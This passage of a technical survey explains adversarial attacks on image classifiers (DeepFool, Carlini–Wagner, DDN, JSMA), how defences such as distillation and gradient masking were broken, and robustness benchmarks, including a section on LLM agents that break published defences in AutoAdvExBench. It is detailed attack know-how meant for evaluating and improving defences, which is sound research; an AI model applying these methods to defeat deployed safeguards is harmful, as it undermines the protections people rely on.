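δ = −s(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

The length of this perturbation is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂. In the earlier linear example, the frog scored 0.5 and the vector of 3,072 weights had length 0.55, so the L2 distance to the boundary with "ship" was 0.90.

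A network has many classes and curved boundaries. DeepFool treats each logit as linear around the current picture. For every wrong class k it computes

w_k = ∇z_k(x) − ∇z_y(x) and distance_k = (z_y(x) − z_k(x)) / ‖w_k‖₂

It then picks the class with the smallest distance and steps onto that class's estimated boundary:

δ = (z_y(x) − z_k(x)) w_k / ‖w_k‖₂²

Because the real boundary is curved, the step may not reach it. DeepFool then computes new gradients at the new point and repeats the step until the label changes.

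Suppose a picture has only two values, both 0.5, and the network classifies it as a frog. The truck logit is 0.2 below the frog logit, with w = (1, 0). The ship logit is 0.5 below, with w = (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The ship boundary is closer even though the ship logit is further behind. It is 0.5/5 = 0.1 away, compared with 0.2 for the truck boundary, because the gap to the ship logit can close five times as fast. DeepFool therefore moves the picture by 0.5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.06, 0.08), to (0.56, 0.58). If the network were linear there, the frog and ship logits would now be equal. Implementations push slightly further to cross the boundary.

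For L∞, the attack divides by the sum of the absolute entries of w_k instead of the length of w_k, and changes every value by the same amount. In the example, both values would rise by 0.5/7, or about 0.071.

DeepFool often finishes after a few steps, so it needs very little computation. But it stops at the first adversarial example it reaches, even if a closer one exists. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) therefore describes it as a heuristic that is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

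### The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to a weighted sum, and tested each part of it. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

In the L-BFGS attack c multiplies the distance, but here it multiplies the loss f, so a larger c gives more weight to producing the wrong label. The Carlini–Wagner attack aims for a target class t. For an untargeted result, the attacker can run it against every wrong class and keep the adversarial example closest to the original image.

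To keep pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner search over a new variable w_i for each entry and set

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 whatever w_i is. A w_i of 0 gives mid-grey and a w_i of 2 gives 0.98. Because no clipping is needed, the attack can use Adam, an optimiser that bases each step partly on earlier ones. Clipping can interfere with such an optimiser by changing the picture after each step. But in Carlini and Wagner's own tests on MNIST, clipping after each step gave slightly smaller perturbations (3.41 on average, against 3.47 with tanh), so the attack's strength does not come from the tanh formula.

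The loss compares logits:

f(x′) = max(max z_k(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ), with the inner maximum over k ≠ t

With κ = 0, f falls to zero when the target logit reaches the largest of the other logits. While f is zero, only the distance term affects the optimisation, and it moves the image back towards the original. With a positive κ, the confidence parameter, f reaches zero only when the target logit leads all the others by κ. If all but two classes have negligible probability, a lead of 5 gives the target a probability of about 99.3%. Adversarial examples made with a higher κ need larger perturbations, but Carlini and Wagner found that they transfer better to other models.

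The attacker still has to find the constant c by trial. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always worked, but the perturbations grew, because the first steps moved quickly towards the target class without keeping the distance small. The smallest c that works is usually best, and Carlini and Wagner look for it by binary search. In their tests they tried 20 values of c for each picture and ran Adam for 10,000 steps with each value, a total of 200,000 gradient steps per attack. Gradient descent can also stop at a poor solution, so the attack can start from several random points near the original picture.

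With perturbations this small, rounding pixel values to the whole numbers stored in an image file can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, if the attack no longer works, repair it by changing one value at a time. They count an attack as successful only if the rounded image fools the network.

### Why the loss uses logits

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST, with random target classes. With the tanh variable, attacks using the logit difference succeeded every time, at an average L2 distance of 3.47. Attacks using cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but their average distance was about 25% larger, at 4.35. A loss based directly on the target class's probability succeeded only 55% of the time.

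Carlini and Wagner explain the differences in terms of c. Along a straight line from a picture to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly. Softmax turns that line into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply. On the flat part, the attack changes the picture only if c is enormous. Once the curve steepens, the same c makes the loss outweigh the distance term, and the attack changes the picture much more than necessary. They measured a gradient about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original picture. The logit difference has a similar slope along the whole line, so one value of c can work throughout.

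This account fits the probability loss well, but it is less convincing for cross-entropy, to which Carlini and Wagner also apply it. Replacing y with t in the gradient formula above shows that the gradient of targeted cross-entropy is at full strength while the target's probability is near zero. By contrast, the untargeted form starts with a gradient near zero when the network is confident in the right answer. Rounding can stall either form if the software computes the probabilities before the loss. This happened on networks protected by defensive distillation, which stopped earlier attacks but failed against the logit-based ones.

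### The L∞ attack and the early results

Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needs a different distance term, because L∞ depends only on the largest change. If one pixel value has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the gradient of the L∞ norm reduces only the first change. The second may then grow past it, and the search alternates between reducing one and reducing the other. The attack therefore penalizes every change larger than a threshold τ, in proportion to the excess. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and continues from the current solution. It stops when it can no longer keep all the changes below τ.

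Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on undefended networks. These are the average distances for untargeted attacks, or for the easiest target class:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (L2) | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Fast gradient sign (L∞) | 0.22 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Iterative gradient sign (L∞) | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
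| Carlini–Wagner (L∞) | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack improved on earlier attacks by a large margin in L2 but only a small one in L∞, where iterative gradient sign found slightly closer examples on CIFAR-10. The L∞ methods differed more when the target was a random ImageNet class. Fast gradient sign reached the target 2% of the time, iterative gradient sign reached it 99% of the time at an average distance of 0.01, and Carlini–Wagner always reached it, at an average distance of 0.006.

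These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate on unaltered pictures. The new L2 and L∞ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones (10 times as long as iterative gradient sign), so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better method from that of a longer search.

### Avoiding the search over c

Most of the computation in the Carlini–Wagner attack goes into repeating the whole search for each value of c. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), an L2 attack from 2019, removes c. The gradient of the loss sets only the direction of each step, and a separate radius sets the length of the perturbation. After each step, the attack rescales the perturbation to the current radius. The radius shrinks a little if the picture is already adversarial and grows if it isn't.

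With changes of 5%, for example, if a perturbation with a radius of 0.50 fools the classifier, the radius shrinks to 0.475. If that also works, it shrinks to 0.451, and if 0.451 fails, it grows back to 0.474. The perturbation stays near the class boundary while the gradient steps turn it towards a closer part of that boundary. The attack needs only one run and returns the smallest adversarial perturbation it found.

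Fast minimum-norm (FMN), from 2021, extends this idea to L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It keeps the best perturbation so far and, after a success, shrinks the radius towards that perturbation's size. The changes in radius become smaller as the run goes on. Primal–dual gradient descent (PDGD), its proximal variant PDPGD and the augmented Lagrangian attack ALMA instead use a constant like c, but adjust it during a single run.

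### Which attacks lead at equal computation

Papers that introduce new attacks usually report that they beat old ones, but the new attacks often use more computation or are tested on different networks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. It limited every implementation to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture, or about 1,000 gradient steps. Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as PGD, had to use the same 2,000 passes to search for the smallest budget that worked.

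The score, called optimality, measures how close an attack comes to the best known result. For each picture, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found, and treats these as the work of one ideal attack. It then plots robust accuracy against the budget for each attack and measures the area A under the curve:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered pictures, A* is the ideal attack's area, and ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal attack brings robust accuracy to zero. A score of 100% means the attack matched the ideal one, which is only as good as the attacks in the pool.

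In L2, DDN came first on ImageNet and tied with Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, at 92.9%. In L∞, targeted Auto-PGD came first on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, ordinary Auto-PGD came second with 97.5%, and the basic iterative method of 2016 came third with 94.6%.

The averages hide large differences between networks. These are the L2 scores on CIFAR-10, using the best implementation of each attack:

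| Network | DDN | Auto-PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 67.2% | 45.5% |
| Adversarially trained (2019) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 95.2% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| Adversarially trained (2023) | 96.6% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 81.1% | 60.3% | 58.0% | 45.6% |
| Defence that masks gradients | 83.2% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 1.2% | 38.6% |

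On the first three networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack is within three points of DDN, even though the limit cut it from 200,000 gradient steps to about 1,000. It falls well behind on the other two. DDN is clearly better than Auto-PGD on one network and clearly worse on another, which is a good reason to run both. DeepFool scores low partly because it stops early, usually with most of its allowance unused.

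An attack's implementation can affect its score as much as the choice of attack. On the network from 2019, five libraries' versions of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack scored from 44.8% to 95.2%. On the same network, the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack scored 61.7% in one library and 0.6% in another. For Auto-PGD on ImageNet in L2, the original code scored 36.2% and a second library's version 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code used cross-entropy and the other version used DLR, which fits what Croce and Hein had found about the loss.

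Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient or keep only its signs, so its size doesn't determine how much the image changes. None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size. Few of the top attacks used momentum or Adam, the optimiser Carlini and Wagner chose, so the choice of Adam seems to matter less than controlling the step size well.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) studied which attacks work best together when they share a limited number of passes. They built ensembles on 17 defended networks, adding attacks according to how much each improved the result per pass, and tested them on 13 other networks. They also adapted Auto-PGD to search for the smallest perturbation in a single run by shrinking and growing the radius, as FMN does.

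With 12,000 passes per picture, the L2 ensemble consisted of PDGD, ALMA and the adapted Auto-PGD. The L∞ ensemble used most of its passes on the adapted Auto-PGD and PDPGD, plus one run of FMN. DDN was in the pool but not in the L2 ensemble. It could still be a good attack, because adding an attack that succeeds on the same pictures as the other members doesn't improve an ensemble.

At the standard L2 budgets, this ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks, leaving robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. In L∞ it did so on only five, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. Scionis and colleagues think L∞ attacks are close to saturation on these defences because researchers have worked on that norm the most. Tripling the L∞ ensemble's allowance from 4,000 to 12,000 passes raised its average optimality by only 0.28 points, to 99.57%.

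## Defences, misleading gradients and how robustness is measured

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy. If PGD leaves a network at 60%, a better attack may bring it down to 40%, and running more attacks cannot prove that 40% is the minimum. A lower limit requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Carlini and Wagner pointed out in 2016 that such proofs are much harder to obtain, while an upper limit from a weak attack may not be very informative.

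For a linear classifier, the two limits are equal. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) proves that the label can't change under an L∞ budget ε if the margin exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier linear example, the frog scored 0.5 and the absolute weights add up to 30.72. So no change smaller than 0.0163 per value, about 4 levels out of 255, can turn the frog into a ship, and a sign step just above that size does.

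Deep networks have no such exact formula. Researchers can bound how much each layer amplifies a change and multiply the bounds to get a limit for the whole network, but the result is usually far too pessimistic. Ten layers that can each double a change give a factor of 1,024, though hardly any real perturbation doubles at every layer. Most researchers therefore test a defence by attacking it, and many published defences looked strong only because the attacks were weak.

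### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation in 2016. It relies on a temperature T, a constant that divides every logit before the softmax. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as T = 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training pictures and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
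3. Train a second network of the same size on these soft labels, still at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie. The method needed only one retraining, and it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Higher temperatures seemed to give more protection. On MNIST, the attack success rate was 91% at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

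The protection came from the change of temperature in step 4. During training, the software divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At T = 1, the software no longer reduces them, so they stay large. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

Logits this large cause the rounding problem that Auto-PGD's second loss avoids. The computed cross-entropy gradient is zero for almost every picture, so the attack has no gradient to follow. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the boundaries between classes don't move.

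In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a simple repair to the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, which changes as few pixels as possible. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and made two smaller changes. Success on distilled MNIST networks rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 36 changed pixels. The same attack succeeded only 86% of the time on an ordinary network, with 45 changed pixels, but the comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

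Their attacks based on the logit difference, which need no division by T, then succeeded on 100% of pictures under L0, L2 and L∞. Distillation made the attacker's job slightly harder, raising the average L2 distance for random target classes from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But 0.60 is only about a third of the L2 distance produced by changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255. Carlini and Wagner also fooled distilled networks with high-confidence adversarial examples made on undefended networks, which requires no gradient from the distilled network.

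Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had argued, without a proof, that the defences resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, which came from three sources.

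**Shattered gradients.** Some defences include a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the derivative is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this by running the picture through the real defence but replacing the rounding step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Rounding changes a picture very little, so the smooth function can simply return its input unchanged. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded picture and uses it to alter the unrounded one. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations.

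**Stochastic gradients.** Other defences resize the picture at random or switch off random neurons, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws before each step of the attack. This average estimates the gradient of the classifier's expected output, which the attacker wants to change.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients.** A defence may run an optimisation loop, for example to replace the input with the most similar picture that a generative model can produce. A gradient passed back through every iteration of the loop can shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. The attacker avoids the loop by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes the picture as x = h(z), where h produces only such pictures, and takes the gradient with respect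 to z.

Athalye and colleagues used the perturbation budgets that the designers had chosen. They completely broke six of the seven defences that masked their gradients, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%. Some designers had combined their method with adversarial training, but these figures are for the method alone. The seventh defence, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. Its basic principle gave no protection either, but flaws in its generative model made the theoretically best attack fail in practice. The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% at half the budget.

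Athalye and colleagues also list checks for masking. A single-step attack should not beat a multi-step one, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A much larger budget should raise the success rate, and an unlimited budget should raise it to 100%, since the attacker could then replace the whole image. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the gradients are useful, but failing any of them is strong evidence that the attack is at fault.

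*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) estimates how common adversarial perturbations are around a picture, in addition to checking whether any exist. Most of the defences that strong attacks had broken did not reduce the number of these perturbations at all, which is another reason to distrust those defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for each defence is slow and takes expertise, so the usual first test is AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy as its loss and the other using the difference of logits ratio. The third, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

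The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients, so masking doesn't affect it. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the classifier's scores move closer to a mistake. A good gradient attack usually beats this kind of search, so if Square Attack succeeds where the other three fail, the network has one of the symptoms above.

Running the whole ensemble takes a lot of computation, and shortcuts make a defence look better. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only Square Attack and the two versions of Auto-PGD, on a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point above the official ones.

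Those official figures come from *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up to compare defences under the same attacks. It accepts only networks that have generally non-zero gradients, produce their output without randomness and run no optimisation loop. These rules exclude the three sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues described, because one fixed set of attacks cannot test such defences fairly.

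Even with these rules, some early entries did very badly. In a late-2020 copy of the CIFAR-10 list, RobustBench reports a robust accuracy of 1.35% or less for four defences, two of which had appeared at major conferences.

AutoAttack can also overestimate a defence's robustness. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operator that removes small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. This flattens parts of the network's response, so the gradient carries less information there. AutoAttack left the strongest MeanSparse network with 75.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would have been a record. But RobustBench also reports that Auto-PGD combined with BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, below the network without the operator. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the same kind of attack cut another MeanSparse network on RobustBench from 44.78% to 42.25%. These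 drops of two to three points are small compared with the collapses of 2018, but they were enough to change the ranking.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training process. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss over the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

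minimise over θ: E [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

E is the average over training pictures x and their labels y. The maximisation is the attacker's problem from the start of this report, and the minimisation is ordinary training. The program alternates between the two, attacking each batch of pictures with PGD and then updating the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. It has to keep making new adversarial examples because each update changes the network they must fool.

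Training against the perturbations that PGD finds does not guarantee robustness, because they may not be the worst ones. It is also slow. With seven PGD steps, each weight update needs seven extra gradient computations, so training takes about eight times as much compute. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues noted that researchers had found the method difficult to apply at the scale of ImageNet, and that training only on L∞ examples gives limited protection under other norms.

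Robust accuracy has improved considerably since the first results of Mądry and colleagues:

| Network | Test | Unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader in late 2020 | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Leader in mid-2026 | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Leader in mid-2026 | ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

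The current CIFAR-10 leader dates from 2024. Its designers trained it with an extra 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. It still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack. The ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The ImageNet network also uses the MeanSparse operator, so its true robustness may be a percentage point or two lower. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so either progress has slowed or people have stopped submitting.

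Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same network would have been without the defence. Bunzel compared 184 networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss in accuracy on unaltered pictures was 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 under L∞, 3.5 for CIFAR-10 under L2, 8.5 for ImageNet and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss for CIFAR-10 under L∞ is 7.9 points, so the substitutes don't seem to distort that result much.

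The average gap grows to 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞ and 17.9 on ImageNet when the comparison is with the best ordinary classifier of any design. Part of that gap comes from better architectures and more training data, so it overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. Some loss is expected if Ilyas and colleagues are right that fragile patterns carry real information about the class, because a robust network has to give those patterns up.

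### Randomized smoothing

Certified defences come with a proof of robustness. The best-known one that works for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019. It builds a smoothed classifier from any classifier f. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, records the label that f gives, repeats this thousands of times, and returns the most common label.

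Let p be the probability that f labels a noisy copy of the picture "frog". If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's label can't change under any perturbation with an L2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.32. With p = 0.99, R rises to 0.58.

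In the proof, the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and a perturbation δ moves the cloud's centre by ‖δ‖₂. If that distance is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and f gives the same label to any point they share. In the worst case, where the boundary of f is a flat surface at right angles to δ, the probability of "frog" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. The proof makes no assumption about how f works, so the certificate covers any attack within that radius, including those not yet invented.

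The certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same, but not that it is right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least ε. The certificate does not cover f used without the noise.

Since the program can't compute p exactly, it estimates a lower bound from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "frog", the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.993, which limits R to 2.46σ. The sampling has up to a 0.1% chance of giving too high a bound, in which case the certificate may be wrong. More samples allow a larger radius but take longer, which is a problem for a car that has to process many frames a second. More noise also increases R for a given p, but it hides detail in the picture, which makes f less accurate.

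The guarantee is also weak when converted to another norm. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an L2 radius of 0.32 guarantees safety only against L∞ changes of up to about 1.5/255. The guarantee doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign or a small rotation if it changes the pixel values by more than R in L2 norm.

### Detectors

A detector is meant to reject altered inputs before they do harm, without changing the classifier. Adversarial examples often leave statistical traces, and a detector can learn to recognise those left by existing attacks. But an attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the loss and follow the gradient of the sum to search for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Testing a detector on ordinary adversarial examples therefore shows only that it catches attackers who don't know about it.

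This failure is common. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a single 2017 paper. Athalye and colleagues also included a detector among the defences they broke, reducing its accuracy to 5%. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences of all kinds that later work showed to be ineffective.

A more recent approach, *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a batch of recent inputs follows the same distribution as a reference set of clean pictures. To set the alarm threshold, it mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and measures the difference between the two parts each time. A threshold that only 5% of these splits exceed gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% on clean inputs.

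An older version of this test, which mainly compares averages, detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 pictures but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues instead measure how widely the network's internal features spread and how much they shift when the program adds noise to the picture. At 4/255, their test detected nearly every batch of ten.

They also report that the detector withstood an attack designed to evade it. That is the right test, but they designed the attack themselves, and others have already defeated an earlier detector based on diffusion models with adaptive attacks. Their method also can't distinguish an attack from a harmless change with the same statistical effect on the inputs. And it needs a fair number of adversarial pictures in each batch (they tested shares down to 20%), so it offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one picture to get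 through.

### AI agents that break defences

Much of the work of breaking a defence is reading research code and adapting known attacks to it, so the task suits AI agents. Carlini and colleagues built the AutoAdvExBench benchmark to measure how well agents do this without human help. An agent may receive the defence's code, the paper that describes it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of those pictures. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

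The benchmark has 51 real implementations of defences, taken from 46 papers, and 24 cleaner ones from a self-study course. In the first version, from March 2025, the agent worked in four stages. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the real code, the agent got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a multi-step attack broke 11 of the 51, or 21%.

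Most failures therefore came before the attack itself began. When the agent reached a defence with masked gradients, it never correctly identified a fix. In one case, it invented a gradient for an operation that had no derivative, but this gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples. The agents also kept calling functions that don't exist in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, so no model broke any of the 16 defences written for that version.

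The scores rose within months. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Success on the exercises poorly predicted success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises (75% against 79%) but broke only 13% of the real defences.

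Breaking a defence in the benchmark does not always mean that the published method is broken, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes had to simplify a defence or guess its settings. Some of the defences also had published attacks that a model could have seen in training, though giving the agent the attack paper did not help it much. The larger problem is that the scores are old. AI agents have become much better at long programming tasks since mid-2025, so current ones would probably score well above 37%. Attacks already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the first version, so a designer can reasonably run such an agent against a new defence before publishing it.

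## L0 attacks that search for the fewest changed pixels

A minimum-norm L0 attack looks for the smallest set of pixels that can change the label. This is easy for a linear classifier with two classes, because the attacker can change the values with the largest predicted gains until the label flips. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on which others have changed, so the attacker would have to compare whole sets of pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten pixels.

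The number of changed values has no useful gradient, because it stays the same when a changed value moves further and jumps by one when an unchanged value moves at all. The set of allowed perturbations is also not convex, so the average of two allowed perturbations may not be allowed. If only one value may change, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), changes two values.

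Finding the fewest pixels an attack must change is NP-hard, as Cinà and colleagues note. No known method solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Practical attacks therefore use approximations and may change more pixels than necessary.

### Adding pixels greedily

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Carlini and Wagner later repaired to defeat defensive distillation. It is a targeted attack that builds up a set of changed pixels step by step. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, which for MNIST has 10 × 784 entries. From it the attack computes two numbers for each pixel i:

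αᵢ = the derivative of the target class's output

βᵢ = the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs

Brightening the pixel helps the attack if α is positive and β is negative, because the target class's output then rises while the combined output of the other classes falls. The pixel's saliency score is α|β| in that case and zero otherwise.

Very few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pixels in pairs, summing their α values and their β values separately. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and fails because it slightly helps the other classes. A second has α = −0.5 and β = −6, and fails because it slightly hurts the target. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6. The example only works with logits. Probabilities add up to 1, so any gain for the target is an equal loss for the other classes,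 and the two conditions always hold or fail together.

The attack turns the best pair of pixels fully white, removes them from the search and recomputes the Jacobian. It stops when the network assigns the target label, when no pixels are left to search, or when it reaches a preset limit. If the limit is 10% of an MNIST image, the attack can change at most 39 pairs, or 78 pixels. To darken pixels instead, the attack chooses them with a second version of the score.

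Papernot and colleagues made a standard MNIST network output the chosen wrong digit in 97.10% of attempts, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. Each attack took less than a second.

Carlini and Wagner point out that the logit version wrongly treats all the wrong classes as equally important. If a pixel raises the target logit by 10 but also raises the logit of the least likely class by 15, the attack rejects it, even though the classifier would not have chosen that class anyway. The search over pairs also scales badly, because the attack has to score every pair at every step. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but an ImageNet image has tens of billions of pairs of values. If the attack doesn't search over pairs, its success rate falls sharply.

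### Removing pixels one at a time

Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It begins with every pixel free to change and removes the ones it can do without:

1. Run the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still free.
2. At the adversarial example this produces, compute the gradient of the attack's loss.
3. For each free pixel, multiply the gradient by the change the attack made to that pixel. The size of the product estimates how much the pixel contributed.
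4. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last adversarial example it found.

Suppose one pixel changed by 0.5 and has a gradient of size 0.1, while another changed by 0.1 and has a gradient of size 2. Multiplying change by gradient gives 0.05 and 0.2, so the attack freezes the first pixel, even though it changed five times as much. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but in Carlini and Wagner's tests it left 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

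Each round starts from the previous round's solution, since freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution only slightly. The constant c, which weights the loss against the distance, starts at 0.0001 and doubles until the L2 attack succeeds. With these shortcuts, the L0 attack was about as fast as a single run of the L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but much slower on ImageNet.

On MNIST with a random target class, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average. JSMA, with no limit on the number of pixels, changed 45 when it used probabilities and 56 when it used logits. For the hardest target class, the averages were 33, 100 and 180, respectively. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner recorded JSMA as failing because it needed too much computation, while their attack always succeeded. It changed an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels in untargeted attacks, 410 for a random target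 and 5,200 for the least likely target.

One likely reason for the advantage is that JSMA fixes a pixel at white and never revises it, while the pruning attack readjusts all the remaining pixels in every round. But pruning is greedy too, because it never unfreezes a pixel. The attack could not shrink its final set any further, but a completely different set might be smaller.

### Crossing a flattened boundary

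The L1 norm is the usual convex substitute for L0, since minimising it tends to concentrate the change in a few values. The L1 version of DeepFool treats the class boundary as flat and moves the value with the largest derivative until the picture reaches the boundary. This method ignores the valid range of pixel values. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) found that, on an ImageNet network, it fooled the classifier on nearly every picture while changing only 0.037% of the pixels, but that clipping the results to valid colours cut the success rate to 13%. Clipping has little effect when an attack changes thousands of values slightly, but here the attack depends heavily on each value.

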